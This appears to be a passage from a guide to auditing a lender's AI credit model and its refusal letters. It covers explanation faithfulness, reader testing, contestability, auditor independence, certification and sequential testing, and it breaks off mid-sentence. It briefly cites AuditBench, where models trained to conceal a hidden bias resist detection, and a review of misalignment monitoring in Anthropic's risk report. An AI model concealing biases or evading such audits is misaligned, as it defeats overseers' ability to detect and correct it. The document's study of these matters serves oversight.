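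She shouldn't write that the model refused the application because it inferred that the applicant was an immigrant. The feature might respond to something broader, such as rented housing in large cities, and the model still refused 45 times without the feature. She also couldn't write that the address was the only undisclosed factor. If she had only observed that the feature was active, without intervening on it or changing the file, she could report only that the model's activations contained information related to immigration, and that she hadn't established whether the decision depended on it.

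A search that finds nothing supports an even weaker statement. On the most resistant models in AuditBench, those that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession, the agent succeeded in only 22% of runs on average. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the lender's model has a hidden bias, and that her search would find such a bias 22% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

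0.5 × 0.78 / (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

She can list the features and directions she examined and report that none of them changed the decision, but this doesn't establish that the model is free of bias or that "high debt" was the true reason for the refusal.

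## Testing whether people understand and can use an explanation

An auditor who has established that a reason is true still doesn't know whether the applicant can use it. Suppose a lender refused an applicant mainly because she had used 92% of her cards' credit limit, and the letter gives the reason as "high revolving utilisation". The reason is faithful to the model, but some readers won't understand it, and others will conclude that they use their cards too often. The auditor can find out how people interpret the reason only by giving them the letter and seeing what they do.

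### Designing the test

An applicant, a loan officer and a regulator need an explanation for different purposes, so the auditor first chooses whose understanding to test. She then gives people from that group a task they could get wrong.

| Reader | What the reader needs to do | A possible task |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Decide what to change, or notice a mistake | Read a letter based on a file with a wrong debt figure, and decide whether to challenge the refusal |
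| Loan officer | Know when to overrule the model | Review 20 recommendations, of which four are wrong |
| Regulator | Find out how the model treats applicants in general | Read the documentation and predict the model's decisions on ten new applications |

The auditor gives the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the readers and the same material without it to the rest. If 70% of applicants who read the explanation answer a question correctly, but 68% of the others do too, the explanation probably helped little. She sets the pass mark before seeing any answers, as she does with her other criteria.

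Researchers often ask people to predict the model's decisions on new cases, a task called forward simulation. It is easy to mark, because the auditor only has to run the model to get the right answer. But people who do well at it may do badly at another task.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple statistical model. Some used a model with two inputs and others used a model with eight. Only half of each group could see how much weight the model gave each input. The models made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

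People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights followed theirs. On average, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that seeing the weights had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

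A loan officer could therefore predict the lender's model well and still approve its mistakes. If the lender gives officers explanations so that they can catch errors, the auditor has to test the officers on cases the model gets wrong. She could also try asking officers for their own opinion before showing them the model's. In the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates first, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

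### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the faithfulness of an explanation affects people's understanding. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A small peak or valley in each curve determined its class, and shading marked where the AI had supposedly found it. The researchers moved the shading so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, with about 50 people at each level. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

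| Shading in the right place | Correct predictions | Difference from 100%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Guessing would have given 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was nearly worthless. A lender can't assume that a fairly faithful explanation is fairly useful. Most faithfulness metrics involve removing inputs, but Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a known region, so the auditor can't take a threshold for faithfulness from this table.

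An auditor can set a pass mark as they did, by deciding in advance how large a loss would matter. They chose two extra errors in 20 predictions, or 10 percentage points. The result for 85% was inconclusive because its interval includes both no loss and a loss of more than 10 points. An auditor who treated "no significant difference" as a pass would have approved that explanation only because she had tested too few people. To halve the width of the interval, she would need about four times as many, or 200 in each group.

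Of the 51 people who had perfect shading, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe what the AI was detecting. The study had no group without shading, so it can't establish whether the poor explanations misled people or just failed to help them.

### Satisfied readers

Asking people whether they found the letter clear would be much cheaper than testing them, but their answers are least informative when the explanation is bad, which is when the auditor most needs them. In the same experiment, 37% of the people with the worst explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the best. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

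Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations with almost no content. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice problems, one group got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third group got none. All three groups then solved ten more problems without help.

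| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

Participants did clearly better with useful explanations than with empty ones. They also did better with useful explanations than with none when measured by bonus payments, but not when measured by average error. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty. A lender could send letters as empty as "Our assessment of your application did not support approval" and still get good survey results.

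The three groups' satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly, so adding an explanation may not always raise satisfaction. This is some evidence against the broader claim in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, while their confidence increased. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants would have done much better by always accepting its answers.

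Trust is no better as a measure. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendations and somewhat more likely to rely on its explanations. This helps only if the recommendations are right. One participant reported checking the AI's claims because they didn't trust it, and a lender should want its loan officers to do the same.

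Some explanations do improve decisions. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. This suggests a letter should cite something the reader can check, such as the debt figure in her file.

Readability scores are an even weaker substitute than surveys, because they don't involve a reader. The widely used Flesch formula depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. "We refused you for high debt" and "We refused you for low debt" both score about 102, which is extremely easy to read, even though they contradict each other. An auditor can use a bad score to spot a letter that is too dense, but a good score doesn't show that anyone will understand the letter correctly.

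### Different readers, different results

Results from one audience may not hold for another. In a bird identification study that Baer and colleagues cite, wrong explanations reduced accuracy particularly among non-experts. An auditor who tested the lender's letters on its own staff could therefore miss problems that would mislead applicants.

The reader's role matters as well as her expertise. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications with an AI's help understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. But they were judging other people's applications, so they had little use for advice about what the applicant could have changed. An applicant might find that advice the most useful part of a refusal letter, so an auditor would have to test counterfactual letters on applicants.

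Professional readers can also be less critical than the lender hopes. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment tested advice rather than explanations, but a lender that relies on loan officers to catch unfair refusals should include some in its own test.

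People who build AI systems have had doubts about explanation tools. For the Mozilla Foundation report *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 builders with experience of transparency work and interviewed seven more. Only 19 answered the survey question about trust in explanation methods. Of these, 12 distrusted the explanations, seven were sceptical or unsure, and none fully trusted them. Interviewees said that explanations were often wrong or irrelevant, and that experts in the field where a system was used often didn't admit when they didn't understand one.

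The survey is small and dates from March 2023, so it is poor evidence of what builders think now. The interviewees' remark about experts hiding their confusion is still another reason to give loan officers a task instead of asking whether they understood. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti, is more optimistic and recommends explanation methods as a tool for internal auditors.

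### Writing a notice that is both simple and true

Simplifying a refusal letter can make it false, but making it more exact can make it unreadable. The applicant's estimated risk fell below the lender's 10% cutoff only when the auditor replaced both her debts and her missed payments with average values. A letter that says "We refused your application because of high debt" could therefore mislead her. She may pay down her debts and be refused again because of her missed payments.

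*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns about this problem in benefits decisions and recommends that explanations give every reason, or at least state that there is more than one. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official interpretation of the American credit rule also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason.

A better notice might read:

> We refused your application because of your debts and your missed payments. We would have approved it if both had matched the average for applicants who just qualify. Matching that average on debts alone would not have been enough. This explanation applies to your application of 3 March, and we may have changed our model by the time you apply again.

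Shortening the second sentence to "Lower debts would not have been enough" would make it easier to read, but it might be false. The auditor tested average debts, and with no debts at all the estimate might have fallen below 10%. She could run the model once more with no debts to find out.

The notice includes its last two sentences because people read more into a counterfactual than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, although the model doesn't support this. The paper proposes accompanying each explanation with a card that gives interpretations valid for that model. A lender could instead put the most important warning in the notice itself, as in this example.

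The notice still leaves out the other 28 inputs and any other combination of changes that might have led to approval. A table of all 30 inputs would be more complete, but applicants might overlook the two that mattered.

To choose between these versions, the auditor could show each one to 100 people similar to the lender's applicants, and ask what would happen if this applicant brought only her debts down to the average and applied again under the same rules. The right answer is that the lender would refuse her. The results might be:

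| What readers received | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A refusal with no reason | 45 |
| "High debt" | 20 |
| The notice above | 80 |
| A table of all thirty inputs | 55 |

In this example, "high debt" is worse than giving no reason, because it leads people to expect approval. The notice improves on giving no reason by 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 48. The notice would pass if the auditor had required the low end of the interval to be at least 20 points.

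An auditor shouldn't test whether people understand and can use an explanation by asking them whether the decision seemed fair. Popoola and Sheppard cite a study in which students saw simplified explanations as fairer than complex ones, even though the underlying decisions were equally biased.

### Can the applicant contest the refusal?

A person who fully understands a refusal may still be unable to tell whether it was a mistake. Some researchers therefore argue that an explanation should help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving someone information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error that should trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

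Contesting a past decision often requires different information from getting a better one next time. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level would have led to approval, she can calculate that hers is already below it. But if the bank tells her that a higher income would have led to approval, which may be equally true, she won't discover the error. A simpler way to find the error would be for the bank to show her its figures and ask whether they are correct.

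Discrimination is harder to uncover, since the lender can choose which counterfactual to mention. Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a model that refuses a black woman might also refuse the same applicant as a white woman or a black man, but accept her as a white man. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each can change in only one way. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They accept that this would cost money and that unlimited questions could expose the model.

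Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more sceptical about standard explanations. Suppose a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, and she reasonably considers this absurd. The paper proves that even if she is right, this conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, so its decision about her could still be correct.

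They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Wrong data:** correcting an error in the applicant's file would reverse the decision.
- **Overlooked facts:** something the model doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, outweighs the reasons for refusal.
- **Disagreement between equally good models:** the lender could just as well have ended up with a model that approved her.

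The third can give the applicant a minimum estimate of the chance that a model picked at random is wrong about her. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices it has no strong reason to prefer, and 35 of them approve her while 65 refuse. Either the 35 or the 65 are wrong, depending on which decision the data justify, so the chance is at least about 35%. The lender can still object that it had a good reason to choose the model it uses.

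Contestability is an attractive test because it requires the explanation to be useful to the person with the most to lose, but it is hard to audit because a challenge can fail for reasons unrelated to the refusal letter. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists several, including people having evidence but nowhere to present it, and successful challenges changing nothing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes checking whether people can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive a remedy. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who distinguished between challenges by individuals and by groups, and between courts and other channels. An auditor hired to examine refusal letters may have no mandate to examine all of this.

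An auditor also can't tell from the lender's complaint records whether applicants understand its explanations and can use them. If only three of 10,000 refused applicants successfully challenged the decision, the lender may make very few mistakes, or its letters may give people no way to notice them.

A more informative test would use planted errors. The auditor recruits 200 people and gives each a sheet describing a fictional applicant with debts of $12,000. In half the lender's test files, the debts appear as $38,000. Everyone gets a refusal letter and decides whether to challenge it:

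| Letter | Challenges when the file is wrong | Challenges when the file is right |
|---|---|---|
| "High debt" | 30 out of 100 | 25 out of 100 |
| "High debt. We recorded your debts as $38,000" (or the figure in the file) | 85 out of 100 | 5 out of 100 |

Each row needs a separate group of 200 participants. Results like these would show that the first letter barely helps people tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one, while the second helps a lot. The auditor could then send the 85 justified challenges through the lender's normal review. If the lender's staff corrected only ten of those refusals, the review would be inadequate even though the letter was adequate.

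Clerical errors are the easiest to test, because the participant has the correct figure in front of her. Huang and Grote describe a much harder case, in which a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction seems reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron. To contest the prediction, he would need to know why the model's usual pattern doesn't apply to him. A refused borrower with unusual finances may have the same difficulty. An auditor can't plant an error of that kind unless she has thought of it.

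## Choosing the auditor and stating what the audit shows

The auditor now has test results for the lender's disclosures, its model and its letters. Most people will see only a signed conclusion of a page or two. How much they can infer from it depends on who signed it and exactly what it says.

### Who pays and who can dismiss

A lender that hires its own auditor pays her and can replace her the next year. This gives her a reason to be lenient where the criteria leave room. For instance, the explanation "high debt" passes one defensible criterion and fails a stricter one, so an auditor who wants to keep her client can choose the easier criterion without being dishonest.

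Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Even an auditor who takes no fee needs the company's permission to see its systems, and a company that can withdraw this permission or block her report can put pressure on her. A reader should therefore check who chose the auditor, who could end the work early, and who could change the report.

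The lender could appoint its auditor for a fixed three-year term and promise to publish its reasons if it dismisses her. A regulator could go further and assign auditors from an approved list, with lenders paying into a common fund. That would remove most of the pressure, but the regulator would need staff who can tell good auditors from bad ones.

### X replaces a critical auditor

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert describes what happened after X received an unusually critical audit under the EU's Digital Services Act. Among the auditors of the first 19 platforms and search engines, only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to public health. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these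 risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't provide it.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties. In its published response, it cited the European Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the duties require, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Albert accepts that the Commission might interpret the duties differently but considers this a weak excuse for ignoring the findings altogether.

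X hired BDO for the second year's audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that in many cases advises auditors not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed this advice, so its report has no conclusions on those duties.

Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, since the Act allows it and some other EU audit rules require periodic rotation so that auditors don't become too close to their clients. X may also have had ordinary reasons for preferring BDO, such as price. But AliExpress was the only other company among the 19 to change auditors. X could also have predicted from the association's guidance that BDO would say nothing about the points FTI had criticised. Someone who reads only the second report can't tell whether X fixed those problems.

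The Commission had not formally addressed auditors' practice of withholding conclusions when Albert wrote in December 2025. The Commission fined X that month for breaking transparency duties, but was still investigating how X handled systemic risks.

A lender could do the same thing by replacing an auditor who used the stricter test of its letters with one who uses the easier test. To prevent this, a regulator or large customer could require each new auditor to list the criteria that the lender failed last time and state whether the letters, the criterion or the test has changed since. The lender could still change auditors, but it couldn't hide a bad result by doing so.

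### The skills an audit needs

An audit of refusal letters takes legal, statistical and engineering skills that few people combine. A team without a lawyer may check only that each letter names one important factor, although the American rule requires all the principal reasons. A statistician would know that ten correct letters prove very little about the other 11,990. An engineer is most likely to ask whether anything other than the model can refuse an application, and so to discover the fraud filter. Someone also has to run the tests with readers, which is closer to psychology.

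The lead auditor can hire specialists, but needs to understand enough of their work to notice when one specialist's work doesn't match another's. Suppose the lawyer concludes that the letters must explain the decision, but the engineer tests only whether they explain the model's estimate. Even if both do their jobs well, the audit will miss every refusal caused by the filter.

### What an ISO certificate covers

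The lender may show its customers a certificate instead of an audit opinion. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification firms audit organisations against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms.

ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. That standard requires a certification body to manage threats to its impartiality and to wait at least two years before certifying a management system it consulted on. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including how much time an audit needs and what auditors and the people who decide on certification must know about the technology.

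These rules help keep out firms that know nothing about AI or would be judging their own advice. But the certificate covers the organisation's processes, not individual explanations. The lender's procedure might be to check that every letter contains a reason, with a named manager responsible and a review each quarter. A good certification auditor could criticise that procedure as too weak, but she doesn't have to rerun the model for any refused applicant. The lender could therefore hold a valid certificate while many of its letters give false reasons.

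The general standard also requires certification bodies to stop their clients from using a certificate to imply that a product or service is certified. The lender can therefore write "Our AI management system is certified" on its website, but not "Our loan decisions are certified explainable."

Certificates normally last three years, with a check at least once a year. A lender that retrains its model every month could use 36 versions in that time, and the certificate can remain valid because it doesn't cover a particular version. It is still somewhat useful to the auditor of the letters, because a lender with working procedures for archiving models and inputs is more likely to be able to reproduce an old decision.

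### When only the reviewer sees the evidence

A reader can partly make up for doubts about an auditor by checking her evidence, if the company lets her publish it. Readers can't check evidence that the company withholds from publication, as happened with several 2026 reviews of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. Those reviews concern catastrophic risks rather than explanations, but a lender's auditor could face the same restriction with a secret scoring model.

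In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses such risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the part about misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers didn't intend). The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

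Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also wrote that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and couldn't have known it.

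METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't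 discuss.

METR concluded that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the ranges around this figure:

| What the range covers | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the main measure, centred on 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Results under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
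| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the range of results from other reasonable analyses, so a report that gave only the interval would have made the result look more certain than it was. An auditor would also overstate certainty by reporting an interval for the share of false refusal letters without mentioning that another reference profile would have moved the whole interval.

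In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed Anthropic's own account of this acceleration. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

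The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. The wording "did not reach the required standard" in a refusal letter can mislead in the same way when the applicant narrowly missed it.

#### Is a private review good enough?

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is credible, because details of how a leading company speeds up its research would help competitors. Only a reviewer who has seen both versions can judge whether every redaction was necessary. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In another review, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence separately, which lets readers see how much they have to take on trust.

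Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside verification can do enough to address the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled ways of measuring it. Cotra therefore worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, and argues that relying on opaque judgment prevents the development of safety standards. This is a strong argument about catastrophic risk, where experts disagree about what the evidence means. It applies less to a refusal letter that says a particular change would have led to approval, because an auditor can confirm that by running the model once. She can also publish the criterion and the result without revealing the model.

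An auditor who agrees with a company for reasons the company didn't give can borrow wording from an earlier METR review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The company's evidence included a staff survey in which it had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A lender's auditor may find that the letters are accurate even though the lender's own faithfulness scores don't show it, and her opinion should state both facts.

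Anthropic has since changed its terms, and in October 2026 it began giving METR access similar to an employee's. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that this covers six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Losing the veto matters, but the November assessment shows that a company without one may still be able to remove most of the evidence for a conclusion.

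### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also calls for outside scrutiny. Anthropic, a signatory, summarises the commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That summary includes no requirement about explainability. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

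Standards for internal controls could easily lead to audits like those of the online platforms, in which accountants check procedures and paperwork. As Anthropic describes the pledge and Reuters describes the planned standards, neither would give the lender's auditor a criterion for judging refusal letters. If the lender uses a language model from one of the six companies, it shouldn't treat the company's participation as evidence that the model's stated reasons are true.

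### Reasonable and limited assurance

The wording of an opinion also depends on how much work the auditor did. Under ISAE 3000, the standard that the platforms' auditors used, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states her conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the letters met the criterion in all material respects." For limited assurance, she does less work and states her conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the letters did not meet the criterion."

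Many readers will take both sentences as a pass, even if the auditor tested very little. Suppose that for limited assurance she interviews the staff who maintain the letter software and reruns ten random letters, and all ten are correct. By the usual calculation, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all the letters are false. With 300 correct letters, the limit would be 1%. ISAE 3000 doesn't set a percentage for either level of assurance, so two auditors who both give "reasonable assurance" may have tested very different numbers of letters. The opinion should therefore state how many letters the auditor tested.

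"In all material respects" allows errors too small to affect the reader's decisions. In financial accounts, an auditor can compare an error with the company's profit. Deciding which errors are too small to matter is harder with refusal letters. If the lender sends 12,000 letters and 3% give the wrong reason, an investor may not care, but 360 people have been misinformed. The auditor should set the tolerated error rate in advance, with the applicants in mind, and publish it.

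#### Exclusions from the scope

The lender and the auditor may agree at the start that she won't examine the fraud filter. This is an exclusion, and she can still give a clean opinion on everything else if the opinion mentions the exclusion. If the lender instead promises her the filter and then refuses to hand it over, this is a limitation on her work. She must then qualify her opinion or, if the missing part is important enough, decline to give one.

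A lender that expects trouble from the filter therefore has a reason to exclude it before the work begins. The resulting report looks much better than one with a refusal in it, although the auditor knows equally little about the filter in both cases. She should state how many refusals the exclusion affects, for example: "We did not examine the fraud filter, which made 3,000 of the 15,000 refusals." Without those numbers, readers could mistake the exclusion for a technical detail and not realize that it leaves out a fifth of the refused applicants.

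### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for reporting such context, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report. They reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and derived six kinds of information that an audit report should contain. They also want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. For the lender, a card might look like this:

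| Feature | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and their previous audits of lenders |
| What they evaluated | The model version, the letters covered, and the changes that would make the findings obsolete |
| How they evaluated it | The criterion, the reference profile and the size of the sample |
| Access and resources | The use of an archived model, with no access to the fraud filter, and the time and money available |
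| Integrity | How the lender chose the auditors and what it paid them |
| Review | Who checked the report, and how readers can ask for corrections |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each feature and principle. The overall average was 0.86. The reports scored highest on limitations, at 1.30, and lowest on integrity, at 0.15. Only three gave even minimal information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and none described the evaluators' access comprehensively. Scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

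The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report can get full marks for review by explaining that nobody reviewed it. As with any other disclosure, someone has to check that an audit card is true. Including the reason for the change of auditor in the card would still have helped readers of X's second audit.

### When the model changes

An audit opinion describes a system at a particular time. Staufer and colleagues suggest stating obsolescence criteria, such as substantial further training of the model, a change in the system's components, or a new context of use. After any of these, readers should stop relying on the findings until someone repeats the tests.

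A notice can be false even if the model hasn't changed. The applicant with an estimate of 14% would have had an estimate of 9% with average debts and average missed payments, so her notice said that the lender would have approved her in that case. This was true at a cutoff of 10%. If the lender lowers the cutoff to 8% and keeps the same notice software, the next applicant with the same file will receive a false notice. The auditor should therefore state that a change to the cutoff, the reference profile or the notice software also ends the opinion.

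#### Testing repeatedly without false alarms

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance. If she re-tests after every letter and stops as soon as the result seems bad, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test, and with unlimited tests she would eventually fail any lender.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this with a method that resembles betting. The auditor bets against the claim that the system performs well enough in every sufficiently large group of cases. She can choose the next group in the light of earlier results, and stop whenever she likes. In the simplest version, her stake after *t* cases is

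stake = product over all cases of p(Y; q − δ) / p(Y; q)

where Y is the result of a case (pass or fail), p is the probability of that result, q is the required pass rate, and δ is how far below it she suspects the true rate to be.

Suppose the lender claims that at least 90% of its letters are correct in every large group of applicants, and the auditor suspects a rate of 70% in some of them. She starts with a stake of 1. Each correct letter multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each incorrect one by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If exactly 90% of letters are correct, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and if more are correct, it is below 1. So if the lender's claim is true, her stake does not grow on average.

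She can reject the claim once her stake reaches 20, and the chance that she ever rejects a true claim this way is at most 5%. Three false letters in a row would be enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and so would four among the first nine, which give about 23. She must draw the letters at random from the group she has chosen. She can move on to applicants under 25 because they look promising, but she can't hand-pick the most suspicious letters among them.

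A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues use a second bet against the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find a failing group. Winning this bet shows that the system has passed this auditor's search. It supports the broader conclusion that no group fails only if the search would find a failing group whenever one exists. They warn against drawing that conclusion when the auditor is weak. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases.

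The method tests one system and doesn't by itself show when an old opinion no longer applies. If the lender's letters pass 50 times in a row, the auditor's stake shrinks to a few millionths. If the lender then installs a faulty version, the stake would reach the threshold of 20 only after 15 false letters in a row, instead of the three needed from a stake of 1. The auditor should therefore start again from 1 with each version. But if she does this for 12 monthly versions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year could be 46%. She can keep that chance below 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 240. The stake would then reach the threshold after five false letters in a row.

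### Two opinions on the same model

Suppose the lender hires an auditor to examine the 12,000 letters it sent to applicants whom its credit model refused between January and June 2026. It gives her the archived model and inputs. Before testing, she writes down that a letter passes if the model's estimate falls to the cutoff or below when she replaces the inputs named in the letter with the average values of applicants who only just qualified. She requires at least 90% of letters to pass. She draws 300 letters at random, and 288 pass.

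In the reader test, 80 out of 100 people answer correctly after reading one of the letters, compared with 45 out of 100 after reading a refusal without a reason. The lender's published documentation still doesn't mention the postcode. The auditor doesn't examine the fraud filter or test for discrimination.

The lender would like her to sign this:

> We have audited the lender's AI and certify that it is transparent and explainable. Every refused applicant receives the true reason for the decision, in terms she can understand.

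Her evidence supports this instead:

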